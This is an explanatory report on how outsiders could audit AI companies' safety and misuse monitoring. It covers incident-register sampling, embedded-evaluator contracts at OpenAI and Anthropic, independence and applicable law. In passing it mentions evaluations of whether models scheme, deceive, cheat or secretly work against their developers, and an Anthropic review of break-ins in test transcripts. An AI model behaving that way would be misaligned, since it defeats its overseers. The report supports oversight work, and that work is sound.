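Sometimes the user will agree to let an auditor read the conversations. People planning attacks rarely will, but someone the company banned by mistake has good reason to. A user who kept a copy can also give it directly to the auditor, who can check whether it matches the company's copy.

Consent should cover a particular file, reader and purpose, because a user who wants a ban overturned has not agreed to have the conversation published in a newspaper. The user's consent may not be enough if the conversation contains private details about someone else, such as a former partner. Users who consent, like those who appeal, are not a representative sample. In a case like Tumbler Ridge, where the user is dead, the auditor needs another way to check the company's account.

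### Sampling the incident register

Even if every incident report a company publishes is accurate, the company decides which incidents to report. Before the shooting, OpenAI had closed the case on the Tumbler Ridge user's account, and nobody outside the company knew about its decision.

An auditor should therefore sample the internal incident register, the company's list of everything it investigated. Suppose the example company's register has 300 incidents for the year, and it published 12. The auditor checks those 12 and draws 30 at random from the other 288, including closed cases and cases the company never reported to anyone. If the company had mishandled 29 of the 288, the sample would have about a 97% chance of including at least one of them.

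But the sample would have only about a 10% chance of including any particular case. The auditor should therefore read every file in the most serious categories, such as cases in which employees considered calling the police but decided against it, and sample the rest.

The register may be incomplete too. To test it, the auditor can check whether it includes incidents known from other sources, such as victims' complaints, police enquiries and any incident reports the law requires. If 40 complaints described serious misuse and only 34 appeared in the register, the company would have to explain the other six. The auditor could also pick 50 of the 2,000 accounts banned for serious misuse and ask why each did or didn't lead to an investigation. This would expose a company that kept its register short by rarely opening investigations.

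Gaps in a company's numbering may also point to unpublished cases. Malpedia, a German catalogue of malware and reports about it, lists 37 labels for groups in Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report. They include GTG-16003, GTG-16005, GTG-16006 and GTG-16008, but not GTG-16004 or GTG-16007. The missing numbers might belong to cases that Anthropic didn't publish or merged with others, or they might never have been assigned. An outsider can't tell, but an auditor with access to the register could look them up.

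A company can miss incidents even when it is trying to be thorough. In July 2026, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 test transcripts and found the three break-ins. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth break-in, from January. Staff found those transcripts in August while preparing files for METR, so the outside review exposed the gap before the reviewers received the files.

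Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is much better evidence than the July search provided, but Claude reviewed only about 2% of the transcripts, so the search could have missed an incident without those signs. An auditor could plant a few invented incidents among the transcripts before the next search and count how many the search finds.

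## Who gets access: contracts, independence and law

An auditor can sample a log, read a case file or run code in an enclave only if the company agrees or the law requires it to give access. So far, most access has come from agreement. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their offices, an arrangement called embedded evaluation or embedded assessment. The contracts for this work show what AI companies currently accept and what an auditor of safety monitoring would still have to negotiate.

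### The September promises

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised independent evaluators the same access as the company's own risk-assessment teams. The access would be permanent, and the evaluators could publish without Anthropic's editorial control, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. Sam Altman pledged "employee-like access" at OpenAI the same day.

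A month later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work under these terms. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members and Anthropic can't veto what they publish. Anthropic has also hired Accenture, a large consulting firm.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors: METR; Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models scheme against their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit research lab; and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models.

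| Assessor | What it examines | Published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour by models in one very large training run | METR sets its priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating by models | Six weeks from early December; one public report |
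| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of such a contract. Transluce's staff will work at OpenAI's offices on devices OpenAI provides. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read transcripts from earlier training and test runs. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

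OpenAI sees Transluce's report before publication and may request redactions of intellectual property and "other non-public information". Transluce also can't publish results about unreleased models. The complete version goes to the Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the foundation that oversees OpenAI.

Apollo's redaction clause is narrower than Transluce's. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the clause, which lets OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. That limit would matter a great deal in an audit of safety monitoring. If an auditor found that the example company's recall was 50%, the figure would be non-public information until the report came out. A company with Transluce's clause could therefore ask the auditor to remove it, but a company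 with Apollo's clause could not do so simply because the figure was unfavourable.

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. If an engineer at the example company told an auditor that the monitor had been off for API traffic for a week, the auditor could check this without the company's confirmation by counting conversations that have no score. If a reviewer said that managers discouraged calls to the police, the log might not show it. OpenAI could decline to confirm such a statement, but Apollo could then report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions.

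Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential. This right is an improvement on the terms in the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025, which required assessors to get written approval before publishing anything and made the contract itself confidential.

Apollo has already used its new freedom to criticise OpenAI. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported a complaint by Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo considers this too narrow for a credible embedded assessment.

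### Do the terms match Altman's pledge?

Many safety researchers say OpenAI's outside assessors do not have enough access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

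OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots because OpenAI started them voluntarily, but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge. Transluce agrees that its access is not "employee-like". The critics are right about this, but the programme is in its first phase, and it is too early to know how it will develop.

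Internal messages would matter even more in an audit of misuse cases. The dispute over Tumbler Ridge is largely about what OpenAI's employees said to one another after the monitor flagged the account. But employees may paste users' conversations into these messages, so an auditor with unrestricted access to Slack could read private text that nobody had selected for the audit.

### Users' conversations are outside the published scope

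In the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI describes the focus as "alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use". Alignment here means whether a model behaves as its developers intend. None of the four published assignments includes sampling users' conversations or measuring how well OpenAI detects misuse by customers. OpenAI and METR have a preliminary agreement for a second assessment, of monitors, but these appear to be monitors that watch the models for misbehaviour.

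Some users' text might still reach the assessors, because Apollo will receive relevant training data and OpenAI trains models on conversations from consumers who have not opted out. But Apollo would not be looking for misuse in that text. Training data is also a poor substitute for the log because it doesn't show what the monitor flagged or how reviewers responded.

Anthropic's broader promise doesn't guarantee an auditor the necessary access either. An evaluator with an ordinary employee's permissions might see none of customers' stored text, as the company's former 30-day retention rule showed. This protects privacy, but it means a contract for auditing safety monitoring has to name the records the auditor needs, such as flags, access logs and a random sample of case files.

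Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on its model. An evaluator who only tests the model can't check whether the company's monitors cover every deployment or how the company responds to worrying behaviour.

### Who pays, selects and can veto

Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is nevertheless paying Accenture to evaluate it, though it acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture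 also helps businesses adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in customers trusting the technology.

Transluce is accepting no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, equipment and workspace. That removes one source of pressure, but few organisations could afford to audit a month's conversations unpaid. OpenAI offers to pay its outside assessors and says that payment never depends on the result, but an assessor may still worry about the next contract. If the example company could replace its auditor every year, an auditor who reported a recall of 50% might expect to lose the work to a more lenient rival. A fixed term of several years would help, as would a common fund paid into by all AI companies.

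An evaluator can also have interests beyond its fee. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He compares Goodfire's assignment to contract work because its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers. The work may be valuable, but it should not count as an independent audit. OpenAI's protocols provide for cooling-off periods and for assessors to disclose conflicts of interest.

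A company that can reject individual auditors has influence over an audit before it begins. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. An AI company would have good reason to screen people who would read private conversations, but it could also misuse that power to exclude a persistent critic. The contract should therefore list the permitted reasons for rejecting someone and let an independent party review any rejection.

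Even without a formal veto, a company can delay bad news. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is reasonable for a misuse monitor, since criminals could exploit a gap before the company repaired it. But the delay needs a fixed limit, such as 90 days, or the company could keep the finding secret by never finishing the repair.

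### How much assurance an audit gives

A company that announces an audit of its monitoring could mean anything from a week of interviews to years of unannounced tests. AVERI, the auditing nonprofit that took part in Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot, has proposed a scale to make such claims comparable. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels. Auditors at the lowest level examine particular systems for a limited time, while those at the highest continuously verify the company's claims, using methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive them.

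At the example company, an audit near the bottom of the scale might examine one month's flags and accept the log without verifying it. An audit near the top would require early commitments to the log, test accounts the company can't recognise, and hardware the company doesn't control. Both audits could produce a figure of 90% recall, but the second figure would deserve far more confidence. No current agreement at OpenAI or Anthropic comes with a published promise to provide that kind of evidence about misuse monitoring.

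*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares designs for internal auditors, who work for the company but report directly to its board. It separates audits of the model, the systems around it, and the company's governance, and it places usage monitoring and the prevention of API abuse with the surrounding systems. The researchers expect audits of those systems to stay valid longer than tests of a model, because logging and access controls change more slowly. That seems right for coverage but less so for recall, which can change whenever the company updates a classifier or criminals find a new way to disguise their requests.

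They also rank information by how deeply an auditor has to look. Structural information includes policies and organisation charts, and procedural information includes internal reports and the design of controls. Operational information comes from interviews and incident records, and technical information includes logs and code. An auditor with only the first two could confirm that the example company has a rule for reviewing flags, but would need incident records and logs to find out whether reviewers follow it.

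In-house auditors create fewer security problems but are less independent, so Gomez and colleagues favour having an internal head of audit work with outside specialists. This could also reduce the number of strangers who read private conversations. At the example company, internal auditors could judge the sample of 400 flagged conversations, and outsiders could recheck 50 of them, which they would have to draw at random themselves. If the internal team had misjudged 40 of the 400, the outsiders would be almost certain to find at least one mistake, but if it had misjudged only four, their chance would be about 41%. The recheck would therefore expose widespread bias but might miss a few carefully chosen errors.

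### Laws that can force a company to open its records

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives auditors stronger rights than any of these contracts do. Article 37 requires very large online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The company must give the auditors all relevant data, let them into its premises and answer their questions. Auditors can't have sold the company related services in the previous 12 months. They also can't audit it for more than ten consecutive years or accept a fee that depends on the result. The company must publish the audit report but may remove confidential information from the public version.

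These audits test whether the company has met its duties under the DSA, including the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks such as the spread of illegal content. They can cover misuse monitoring if the company relies on it to reduce such a risk. For example, an auditor might examine how the company detects fraud, but the law does not specifically require an estimate of recall.

Under Article 40, regulators can demand data to check compliance, and approved researchers can obtain data to study systemic risks and the measures against them. Researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and show that they can protect the data. They apply through a national regulator. Detailed rules for these requests took effect on 29 October 2025. A company can ask the regulator to change a request if it doesn't have the data or if access would seriously endanger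 security or trade secrets. The regulator decides whether to change the request, so the company can't refuse on its own, whereas Dailymotion could in the Christchurch Call pilots.

The size threshold for both articles is 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI reported about 120 million for ChatGPT's search feature over the six months to September 2025. The duties begin only four months after the European Commission notifies a company that it has designated its service, and in late 2025 the Commission was still assessing ChatGPT. Anyone relying on these articles would need to check the Commission's public list of designated services for ChatGPT, and see whether the entry covers the whole chatbot or only search. An audit limited to search could leave out most of the conversations in which people write malware or plan a crime.

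The EU's AI Act gives the Commission a separate power to evaluate general-purpose AI models and to appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can demand access to a model through an API or to its source code. This access would help an investigator test the model's behaviour, but it is not a general right to inspect users' conversations.

In the United States, a court can order a company to hand over records in a lawsuit, as the ChatGPT logs order showed, but an auditor with only a contract can't.

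### Laws that limit what a company can show

A company willing to cooperate still needs a lawful way to share the data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for each use of personal data and limits the data to what is necessary for that purpose. Checking that a safety monitor works may qualify as a legitimate interest, which is one such basis, if it outweighs the users' interests. Reading 400 sampled conversations is much easier to justify than copying all 20,000 flagged ones.

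Conversations about health, religion, politics or sex get extra legal protection. A company needs a further justification for sharing them, such as the user's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, and an audit contract is neither. A statute that required audits and set out safeguards would give auditors a stronger legal basis, which is one reason not to leave access entirely to voluntary agreements.

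The GDPR also complicates independence. A company can use a contractor, called a processor, to handle data on its instructions, but an auditor who followed the company's instructions about what to examine would not be independent. An auditor who chooses what to examine without the company's direction may count as a controller, an organisation with its own legal responsibility for the data, and would then need its own legal basis for reading the conversations.

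Data protection law still applies to data in which codes replace names if the recipient can work out who the people are. The EU's highest court ruled in September 2025 that coded data may not be personal data for a recipient with no reasonable means of identifying anyone. A table of flags by month could meet that test, but the bus driver's conversation probably would not.

The main US restriction is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which bars some services from disclosing the contents of their customers' communications. It protects messages held by services that let people communicate, and data held by services that store or process it for the public. Congress wrote it long before chatbots existed, and their status is doubtful for at least two reasons:

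- A person who writes to a chatbot may be communicating with the company itself. The Act lets the intended recipient of a message consent to its disclosure, so the company could argue that its own consent is enough.
- The protection for storage and processing services applies only if the provider may not use the contents for other purposes. A company whose terms allow it to train models on conversations may fall outside that protection.

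If a court accepted the second argument, a business whose contract forbids training would have more protection than a consumer who left the training setting on. Neither argument is safe enough for a company to send conversations to an auditor without legal advice.

If the Act does apply, the company may disclose contents with the user's consent, or when disclosure is necessary to provide the service or protect the company's own rights or property. It could argue that an audit of its abuse monitoring is necessary for those purposes, but this is harder to argue if the audit is for the public's benefit. A company can generally share records that are not contents, such as the time of a request, with anyone except a government body. A private auditor could therefore receive some records that a government auditor would need legal authority to obtain. It is less clear whether a flag counts as contents,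 because a label such as "bomb-making" reveals what the conversation was about.

These limits are another reason to run code on the company's computers or in an enclave and release only totals. Under the GDPR, the company still has to justify processing the conversations, but it avoids many of the problems of disclosing them.

### Duties to audit and report incidents

Several newer rules deal specifically with advanced AI, including two American state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act.

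| Rule | Start | Outside assessment | Deadline for reporting serious incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | July 2025 | Generally required for the riskiest models, with exceptions | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Not required, but companies must disclose how they use it | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Not required | 72 hours |

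The safety part of the EU code covers four main risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. It lists monitoring prompts and responses as one possible safeguard, so it covers some misuse monitoring, but largely not for ordinary fraud. The code provides for outside evaluators to test models but does not give them general access to users' conversations.

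The eighth commitment in the safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires companies to make someone responsible for assuring the board that they manage systemic risks adequately. Gomez and colleagues explain that the company can choose who provides this assurance, including an in-house team. The Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose AI models apply from 2 August 2026.

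SB 53's main duties apply to developers that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a single incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage. The Tumbler Ridge shooting, with eight victims, would be far below that threshold even if a chatbot had helped plan it. A prevented attack on a railway bridge would probably not be a reportable incident either, because nobody was hurt. Under the EU code, a single death can make an incident reportable if the model directly or indirectly led to it.

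An auditor's findings could still have consequences in California. SB 53 forbids these companies from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk or follow their plans, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation. If the example company's plan relied on a monitor for biological weapons, claiming a recall of 90% after its own tests had shown 20% could break the law. A false claim about catching romance scams probably wouldn't violate SB 53.

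New York's law has closely followed California's since the state's governor and legislature agreed to amend it. Its 72-hour reporting deadline is shorter than California's and would bring some incidents to the state's attention sooner, but a company can't meet that deadline for incidents its monitor has missed. None of the three rules requires a company to publish its monitor's recall.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, comes closest to a general promise of outside audits. Anthropic describes it as a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal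 controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start work before those standards are set.

The Accord is voluntary, and a company could meet the deadline without opening its log. OpenAI already presents its November pilots as fulfilling its commitments under the Accord, according to Mowshowitz, although the pilots' published scope doesn't include misuse by customers. The January standards could close that gap by requiring companies to give auditors a random sample of flags, the incident register and a way to plant test conversations.
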